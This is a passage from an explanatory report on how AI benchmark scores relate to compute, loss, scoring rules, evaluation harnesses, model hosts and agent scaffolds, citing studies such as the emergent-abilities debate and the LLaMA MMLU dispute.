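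The supply of computing power is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as raw compute capacity. That growth rate is above the low end of Gundlach's range for rising frontier costs but far below the high end, and more users are sharing the capacity. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage if current trends continue. The best models would then become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller models that soon match today's frontier.

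### Do these gains count against a plateau?

Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can't refute the claim that pure scaling has plateaued, because they don't come from larger pretraining runs. They don't confirm it either, since a lab may choose reinforcement learning just because it is currently cheaper. Greenblatt adds that reinforcement learning benefits more from small models, and that small models let researchers test ideas faster. Labs could limit model size for either reason even if scaling laws still hold.

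The two kinds of training also work together. When Khatri's team applied their recipe to a larger model, which uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, it needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to surpass the 8-billion-parameter model, and its performance ceiling was much higher. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's pretraining loss predicts its performance after reinforcement learning more closely than its performance just before. For models with 20 million parameters, the loss also predicted the ceiling. Such models are very small, and nobody has published the same comparison for frontier systems.

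If this relationship holds at larger scale, a better base model helps a lab more when the lab also invests in reinforcement learning, and weak pretraining would eventually limit what reinforcement learning can add. Recent gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are compatible with any plateau in pure scaling. They are direct evidence only against the broader claim that AI progress as a whole has stopped, and it is unclear how long they can continue given the rising cost of frontier results.

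## How a lower loss becomes a benchmark score

A language model's benchmark scores usually improve as its loss falls, but unevenly. Even when the loss falls steadily, a score can stay near zero, rise sharply within one or two model generations, and then level off near 100%. Much of this unevenness comes from how tests convert answers into points.

### The S-shaped curve

Test designers often assume that scores depend on ability through a logistic curve:

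score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is how far the model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the test. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. Each further unit of ability multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7, so the score rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, so the last steps look like a plateau on a chart, although the model's ability rose by the same amount each time. The improvement is easier to see in the error rate, which the last step cuts from 4.7% to 1.8%.

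The lower half of the curve mirrors the upper half. A model four units below the test's difficulty scores 2%, and each of the next three units raises its score, to 5%, 12% and then 27%. Scores on a hard new benchmark can therefore stay near zero, then rise quickly, then level off near 100%, while ability rises at a constant rate.

The logistic curve is an assumption. Other S-shaped curves fit test results about as well but imply different distances between scores, so nobody can show that going from 95% to 98% is exactly as big an improvement as going from 73% to 88%. Still, a smaller gain in points near the top of a test is not evidence of a smaller gain in ability. Faulty questions can also make scores level off well below 100%.

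### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers long disputed how to interpret the bottom of the curve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a flat score cannot be used to predict what the next model will do.

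A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss). If the answer has five tokens and the test gives credit only when all five are right, the model's chance of credit is roughly that probability to the fifth power. In this example, each row halves the loss:

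| Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

Counting only perfect answers gives scores near zero in the first two rows and a steep rise after that, while counting wrong tokens shows steady progress from the start. Small tests exaggerate the contrast, because a model with a true success rate of 0.03% will almost certainly score zero on 100 questions. The calculation treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

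"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring rule. The tests used four models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model was right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

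This is strong evidence about where the jumps came from, but the jumps can still be important. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to anyone using the model. Partial credit is more useful as an early warning, since it can show that a model is improving while its all-or-nothing score is still zero.

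### What later work found

Scoring rules don't explain every jump. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss drops below a certain value, and that this threshold remains even with continuous measures. They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics during single training runs.

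The clearest example involves induction heads, parts of a network that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B C" appeared earlier in a text and "A B" appears again, they help the model predict "C". Researchers tracked this skill by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra context. This measure has no pass/fail threshold, yet it changed abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. The cause may still have been more gradual than the result, since Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many such heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp change.

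A smooth loss curve doesn't prove that individual abilities improve smoothly. Suppose a model suddenly learns a skill that matters for one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1. Its average loss falls by only 0.0004. If the model learns thousands of skills this way, common ones first and rare ones later, its average loss can follow a smooth scaling law even though it learned each skill abruptly.

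Chance also affects benchmark scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition, varying only the random starting conditions, and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. If 20% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the average rises gradually, but a developer who trains only one model at each size may see a failure followed by a success and report a breakthrough. Frontier labs can't afford to repeat their largest runs, so they can't easily rule out chance as the explanation for a sudden jump.

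Forecasting has improved a little. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes small models on a task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how much earlier the ability appears with different amounts of fine-tuning data, researchers could predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times more compute. That is well short of a tenfold increase, so a flat score on a hard task is still weak evidence of how models much larger than those tested would perform.

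### Small gains and long tasks

On short tests, high reliability looks like saturation. On long tasks, the same small gains can make a very large difference. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work this out for a task in which every step has to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, all H steps succeed with probability p^H. Setting that equal to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

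H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

H, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is about 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and about 693 at 99.9%. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of 0.9 percentage points, while the model could handle tasks ten times as long. To go from 10 steps to 20, 40 and then 80, reliability has to rise from 93.3% to 96.6%, 98.3% and 99.1%. Task length can therefore keep doubling while each gain on a short test is about half the previous one.

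Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% means eliminating nine errors out of ten. If errors per step fell only as fast as the loss above the floor does in the published Chinchilla formula, by 29% for each tenfold increase in compute, each increase would let a model complete tasks about 41% longer. Completing tasks ten times longer would take nearly seven tenfold increases. Errors per step need not follow the loss so closely, but compounding alone is a weak argument that further scaling will be worthwhile.

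The formula also assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model tested this way, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the running total within 15 turns. If it had been 99% reliable on every turn, its accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

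To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model saw in its own past answers, the more likely it was to make another. Very large models stayed nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but got worse when it contained mistakes. The formula overestimates how well such models perform. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not become more error-prone after seeing their own mistakes.

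Self-correction has the opposite effect. A model that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of its errors performs like one that errs on 0.1% of steps. A programming agent can sometimes do this by running tests after each change. But the steps in real tasks also vary widely in difficulty. If half of all projects include a step that a model can't do, making the model more reliable on the easy steps will never raise its success rate above 50%.

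The same study measured how many additions models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors were independent, this would imply about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, a difference that few ordinary benchmarks could detect. Sinha and colleagues stress that success on their artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

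### How well compute predicts scores

If benchmark scores followed loss in a known way, developers could forecast them and easily recognise a plateau. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell as models improved, rose and fell, fluctuated, or showed no trend.

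Some of this irregularity came from the way researchers ran the experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one team's scores rose and fell while another's followed a smooth trend. The teams differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In one study, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the models had very similar losses. The trend was clearer among models with a wider range of losses. A benchmark may therefore show no trend only because the models being compared are too similar.

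How well loss predicts a benchmark score also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. Models with the same loss on C4 did equally well on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. But for a given loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better. The same caution applies to OpenAI's loss chart, which covers only code.

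In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. They found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in the training budget on several popular benchmarks. Predicting accuracy directly from the budget also worked better than predicting the loss first and then the score, because errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted score.

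Training data appears to be the most important thing to hold constant when comparing models by loss. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they reach the same loss, even if their size, design or tokenizer differs. OpenAI has almost certainly changed its data since 2023, so two base models with the same loss on its chart may not be equally capable.

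Averaging over many tasks also makes scores easier to predict. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work that could predict the overall BIG-Bench score from compute but not the scores on individual tasks. This makes sense if each task's score follows its own S-curve. When some scores are rising quickly while others level off, the average rises more evenly than any one of them.

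Zhang and colleagues used their leaderboard data to test how well pretraining compute predicts the best scores. They fitted an S-curve to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute, then checked it against models from the following period. If the relationship between compute and top scores had not changed, about 2% of the newer models should have scored above the curve.

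On the four tests where the best scores had barely changed, the actual share stayed within two percentage points of that figure. More models than expected beat the curve in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions. Mathematics was also the main exception among another 2,400 or so models released up to March 2026, probably because post-training can improve mathematics scores more. Base models already score close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below them in mathematics.

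Models with more compute still reach higher scores, so a stable ceiling for a given amount of compute is not evidence that scaling has stopped working. The forecasts are less impressive than they look, because a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The curve describes what developers have achieved so far, so a new training method could push scores above it at any time.

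### A forecast that better use overtook

An older projection by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, shows how quickly this can happen. It estimated how often AI-written programs would pass their tests at different training budgets:

| Computing budget | Projected pass rate |
|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% |
| $100 million | about 75% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | about 90% |

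On these figures, coding ability was close to a plateau, and no affordable amount of compute could get past it. But CSET noted in the same report that record pass rates were already higher than these figures, because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models.

Repeated attempts are one way this could happen. If a model passes 65% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a reliable test picks out a correct program, two attempts succeed 88% of the time and three succeed 96% of the time. By this calculation, three attempts with the $10 million model beat one with the trillion-dollar model. Attempts at the same problem tend to fail together, so the real gain would be smaller. But even half the calculated gain from a second attempt would exceed the ten points that CSET expected from raising the budget to $100 million.

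## How the harness changes scores on question-and-answer tests

Using an existing model in a better way can raise its score even on plain multiple-choice questions. With older models, differences in the harness's prompt, settings and scoring rule could change a score by tens of points. Prompt layout matters much less for the best current models, but the same open model can still score very differently depending on which company hosts it.

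### The choices behind a multiple-choice score

GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions with four options each, so a harness has little to do. Even so, when Epoch AI compared four code libraries that run it, in the December 2025 newsletter essay *Why benchmarking is hard*, no two used the same prompt and settings:

| Library | What the prompt asks for | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
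| EleutherAI's harness | Step-by-step thinking | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | A letter as the final answer | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | A last line with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the question. Leaving it out can put some models at a disadvantage. The French government's chatbot comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), at first ran open models without system prompts, while commercial models usually came with their own. One open model, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably.

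Evaluators also decide how many worked examples to put before the question, usually five for MMLU. The examples show the model that it should reply with a letter. Post-trained models take prompts in a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's words from the model's. Base models don't use one, so a harness that tests both kinds may need two prompts. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) ended the prompt for base models with "the correct answer is:" and asked post-trained models a direct question.

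For a reasoning model, the harness sets the reasoning effort and the maximum length of the reply. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b needs a limit above 32,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI. With a lower limit, the reply can end before the model has given an answer, and the harness then marks the question wrong.

### One question under three scoring rules

A harness can also score a model without reading a reply at all, by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the options. One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the correct answer is A. Suppose that a model reads the question and options and gives these invented probabilities:

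| Option | Letter | Text after the letter | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| C. via hexokinase | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

- **Highest-probability letter:** The harness compares the four letters and picks A, so it marks the model right.
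- **Highest-probability full answer:** The harness multiplies the probability of each letter by that of the text after it. C wins by 0.24 to 0.20, so it marks the model wrong.
- **Generated letter:** The model writes its most likely next token, which is A, so the harness marks it right.

The full-answer rule lowers A's score because the answer is long and contains an unusual name. Each extra token multiplies the total by another number below one. Some harnesses correct for length by averaging the logarithm of the probability over the tokens. If A takes 12 tokens and C takes 6, the averages are −0.13 and −0.24, so A now beats C.

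Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters can also give a different result from having the model generate a letter. Suppose the model's most likely next token is "The", the start of a sentence. A harness that accepts only a letter marks the answer wrong, but one that compares the probabilities of the four letters ignores "The" and may still mark it right.

### The dispute over LLaMA's MMLU score

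In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. To find out why, Hugging Face, the leaderboard's operator, ran three versions of the test on the same models in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The original code, from the benchmark's creators at UC Berkeley, compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, had the model generate a letter. The harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, compared the probabilities of the full answers, and the leaderboard had used this version.

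| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower under EleutherAI's harness than under the other two versions, which put it behind Falcon 40B instead of ahead. GPT-NeoX scored about 7 points higher under EleutherAI's harness than under the other two, where it was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

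The scoring rule is the most likely cause, but EleutherAI's prompt also left out the line that names the topic and added the word "Choices:". In a forum post, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user blamed a fault in how the harness handled tokens, and reported that a later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average. EleutherAI's volunteers then changed the harness to match the original code.

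Hugging Face did not settle which version was best. Comparing letters gave the highest scores on average, so it might have brought out more of what the models could do. But it also restricts a model to four valid answers, which may help weak models too much. And companies that sell access to closed models don't always reveal the probabilities required for this method.

### How a scoring rule can hide the effect of scale

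The choice of version also changed how much a larger model seemed to help. From LLaMA 7B to LLaMA 65B, the MMLU score rose by about 30 points under HELM but only 15 under EleutherAI's harness.

Bondielli and colleagues found a sharper contrast across 95 open models with 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters. They had a language model turn each question and option into a statement, such as "Nitrogen makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere". They measured the perplexity of each statement on its own and counted a model as right if the true statement had the lowest perplexity. Accuracy on this test rose slowly with model size and then levelled off. When the same models answered the questions directly, small ones often scored lower than they had on the statements, but accuracy rose steeply with size and the largest models scored much higher.

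In a smaller test with 51 models, scoring the options by probability in their original multiple-choice context gave the same steep rise as prompting. So the flatter trend came from removing the question and the list of options, not from using probabilities. Neither trend measures only knowledge. Prompting also tests whether a model can follow the format, which instruction tuning improves, and perplexity also depends on how a statement is worded. The study left out reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether the contrast persists in the systems that now lead most benchmarks.

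### How much prompt layout matters

The best-known evidence on layout is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). They kept the words of each prompt and changed only details such as capital letters, spaces, separators and the numbering of options. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

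These gaps were large enough to reverse comparisons between models. If either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points under a different format. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by comparing the probabilities it gave each answer option. When they instead let the model write its answer and had a second language model judge whether it matched the correct one, the standard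 deviation across templates fell from 28 points to about half a point. On MATH, a rule-based checker that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge, so a harness doesn't always need a second model.

This is a strong case against rigid scoring, but prompts may still make a difference. When people graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions, only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. An average can stay stable while individual answers change, because a new template may turn some wrong answers right and about as many right answers wrong.

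Newer models are less sensitive to some changes than to others. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made changes that kept the meaning of the prompt and recorded the largest drop in accuracy from each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
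| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 6.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 points | 0.0 points |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive to prompt changes as smaller open ones. That holds for typos, but harnesses differ in spacing and punctuation more than in typos, and extra characters lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points each. Each figure is also the worst result among several variants, each run only once, so chance inflates it somewhat. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though a swap between two closely matched models counts as a new ranking.

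Other recent results suggest that stronger models cope better with rewording. *CombEval* (2026) gave models pairs of equivalent counting problems that were worded differently. Weaker models, including GPT-5.1, solved both versions noticeably less often than they solved either one, but for GPT-5.5 the difference was only 0.76%. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort with various prompts and temperatures, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance alone could produce that range.

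Tests that demand a strict output format are a likely exception. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) varied the instructions around a fixed task and found that the effect on scores ranged from near zero to larger than the average score. It therefore recommends checking whether a model failed the task or only the format.

### The same model on different hosts

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so several companies often sell access to the same one. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 through different hosts, running the test 32 times on each. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores of 93.3% on six hosts, 83.3% on Amazon, 80.0% on Microsoft Azure, and 36.7% on a host that served a heavily compressed version of the model.

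Azure's low score came from old software that ignored the reasoning setting, so the model ran at medium effort instead of the high effort set in the harness. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days. According to figures relayed by ndurner in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Amazon's version scored 6.3 points below the leading host on GPQA Diamond.

The differences persisted as hosts gained experience with the model. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compared 15 hosts with a reference version on a mix of difficult questions, long documents and tool use. Google Vertex reached 78% of the reference score and Together AI 81%, while most others were above 90%. Amazon reached 104%, probably because of chance or a difference in settings, since the underlying model is the same.

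Epoch AI also found that GPQA Diamond scores differed between hosts for every open model it tested. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off replies, or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. Others rejected requests because of heavy traffic. On Amazon's service, reached through the reseller OpenRouter, gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels because the setting never reached the model. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, so some of the gaps reflect unreliable service rather than worse answers. It normally removes such errors before publishing a score.

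Hosts handled the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Evaluators want to test new models immediately, when hosting faults are most common, so early scores may make a new model look like a smaller advance than it is.

The interface through which a harness sends its requests can also change scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Outsiders have even less information about closed models. The operators of compar:IA say they can't tell whether a commercial reply comes from the model alone or from the model and additional software.

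### Attempts at a standard

EleutherAI's harness and HELM each give evaluators shared code for many benchmarks, so that every model gets the same questions, prompts and scoring. But scores from different harnesses, or from different versions of the same harness, may still not be comparable. Even rerunning the same test setup later can give different results. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared the results with the official records. In one test, a change in the data-processing software had led HELM to select different questions. In another, the official replies from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the new replies contained text and scored slightly above zero.

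In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced OLMES, a written standard for prompt formats and for how to pose each task. It makes scores comparable among those who follow it, but a fixed format can still suit some models better than others. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026) builds on the standard. It separates the task from the harness, so a developer can run the same questions with and without tools. It also compares two models question by question and reports the smallest difference it can distinguish from noise. It is mainly meant for comparing successive versions of a model during development, so it doesn't make rival companies' published scores comparable.

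Every Eval Ever provides a common format for recording results along with the model, host, settings and scoring method, but does not run tests itself. Its database keeps both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores and shows that they came from different harnesses. The format also records how each score was calculated. For example, the same total loss on the same text gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 per token or 8.79 per word.

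But a common format can't supply settings that nobody recorded. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the results in the database don't identify the platform that ran the model. They accept incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results.

Publishing every setting would let others repeat a test, but repeating it with the same prompt doesn't show whether the score depends on that prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore asks researchers to publish the exact template and settings, the number of prompt variants, and how they combined the results. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across plausible prompt formats. Their search over 320 formats cost less than $10 per task with GPT-3.5, but the same search would cost far more with a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning for each question.

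## How the agent scaffold changes scores

On a question-and-answer test, the harness mainly affects how a model receives the question and how the grader reads the reply. An agent's scaffold also controls what the model can do in between, such as which files it can open and whether it can test its own work. In some comparisons, the same model's score differed by more than 20 points between scaffolds. In others, strong coding models scored almost the same with a bare command line as with a full set of tools.

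### The parts of a scaffold

Few scaffolds have all of the parts below. Where one is missing, the model has to do that work itself or go without.

| Part | What it does | How it can fail | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Give the model its goal, tools and rules | They leave out a rule or a required format | Good work fails the grader |
| Tools | Let the model read files, run commands or search the web | A tool is missing or broken | Every model fails the tasks that need it |
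| Action loop | Carries out each request and returns the result | It rejects a slightly malformed request | One slip can cost the whole task |
| Context management | Selects which earlier steps the model still sees | It drops an important detail | Scores fall on long tasks |
| Planning and helper agents | Divide the work among several model calls | A bad plan misdirects the later steps | Weak models may do worse than without a plan |
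| Error recovery | Retries failed steps or tries another approach | It repeats a request that can't succeed | The run ends with nothing to grade |
| Self-checking | Has the model test or review its work | It approves a wrong solution | A task the model could have fixed scores zero |
| Stopping rule | Ends the run | It stops too early or too late | Unfinished work scores zero, or costs rise |

Adding parts to a scaffold doesn't always help. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, whose agent went from completing 80% of its tasks to 100% when the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2. Each tool's description takes up context, and more tools give the model more chances to pick the wrong one. This is one company's report on its own product, so it shows that removing tools can help but not how often it does.

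Small differences in the action loop can affect scores too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a customer-service test. The tool-calling scaffold ends the run if the model sends a malformed request, but the ReAct scaffold, in which the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and acting, lets the run continue after the same error.

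Context management affects cost as well as accuracy. In the simplest design, the scaffold resends the whole history with every request. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 110,000 tokens over a 10-step run and 1.64 million over a 40-step run. The history can also exceed the model's context limit. This happened in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which reran the failed tasks with a rule that dropped the oldest tool results once the input passed 200,000 tokens. Such a rule keeps the agent running, but the model may repeat work whose results were dropped.

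Planning can hurt a weak model. One of Starace's scaffolds had the model write a plan without using any tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier questions with this scaffold, 23 percentage points lower than with its best scaffold.

A scaffold that recovers from errors for the model can hide differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested seven models on collecting trade records from an unreliable data service. One scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, worked through the pages and submitted the result by itself, and all seven models got perfect scores. When the models had to handle these steps themselves, four still got perfect scores, but GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. These results cover five runs per model on a single task.

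In a follow-up with 30 runs, GPT-4o always began by requesting page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. In 14 runs it eventually tried page 1 and then completed the task perfectly. In the other 16 it repeated the same request, gave up and submitted an empty file. The error message contributed to these failures by marking the request as worth retrying. A scaffold that responded to repeated errors by suggesting a different request might have prevented all 16 failures.

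Agents seem to do better at programming when they check their own work. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, even with the same scaffold, programming language and run length. Part of the difference may be because easy tasks are also easier to test. Scaffolds also differ in how readily they accept wrong solutions. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) classified the failures of three scaffolds that each made 100 attempts at programming tasks. OpenHands-SDK accepted a plausible but wrong solution 14 times, while Goose and OpenCode never did.

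### One bug fix with two scaffolds

Dan and colleagues describe one task from Tutanota, an email program. When decryption fails, a code library raises an error called CryptoError. The agent has to convert this into the program's own error of the same name, so that the code that handles credentials can report that the stored key is permanently invalid. Hidden tests check the result.

The task is real, but the two runs below are invented. The minimal scaffold in the first run resembles mini-SWE-agent, a program of roughly 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. The version Dan and colleagues used stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds.

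1. The model searches the project for "CryptoError", and the scaffold returns every matching line.
2. The model prints the two relevant files.
3. It tries to change a few lines with a text-replacement command. The search pattern has one space too many, so the command changes nothing and reports no error.
4. It starts the tests, which take two minutes, and the scaffold kills them after 30 seconds. The model starts them again in the background and reads the log later.
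5. The log still shows the old failure. The model looks at the file, sees that its edit is missing, makes it again, reruns the tests and signals that it has finished.

Like the open-source scaffolds Pi and OpenCode, the full scaffold has separate tools for searching, reading and editing, and it has no time limit on commands. In this example it also has a planner and a reviewer.

1. A planning call splits the task in two: convert the error, then confirm that the credentials code handles it.
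2. The search tool returns a short list of files.
3. The edit tool can't find the text that the model wants to replace and reports this at once, so the model corrects its request.
4. The tests finish in a single step.
5. A reviewing call compares the change with the task description before the scaffold ends the run.

Both runs produced the same repair and got the same score. The full scaffold only saved a few steps, because the model in the first run was good enough to detect its own failed edit. A weaker model might have stopped after step 3, and would then have scored zero with the minimal scaffold and one with the full scaffold.

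The full scaffold could also turn a success into a failure. If it shortened the history and dropped the requirement about credentials, the model might repair only half of the problem. Extra software can also cause stranger failures. Pi and OpenCode gave agents a version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, that differed from the grader's. In 13 of Dan and colleagues' runs, an agent rebuilt a component with that version and the grader crashed, so the run counted as a failure.

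### Comparisons with large gaps

Most of the largest published gaps come from leaderboards and company reports. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected many of them in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected others. Starace's figures come from a controlled experiment.

| Test | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
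| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-agent) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-agent) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) |
| GAIA, level 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% (ReAct) | 84% (Planner-Actor-Rater) |

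GPT-4o solved 116 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with SWE-agent and 194 with Agentless, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. SWE-agent lets the model decide each next step, while Agentless takes it through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. A model that often chose poor next steps could benefit from the fixed sequence. But the two scores come from separate public results, and Guo and colleagues warn that such results don't always use the same number of retries or other settings.

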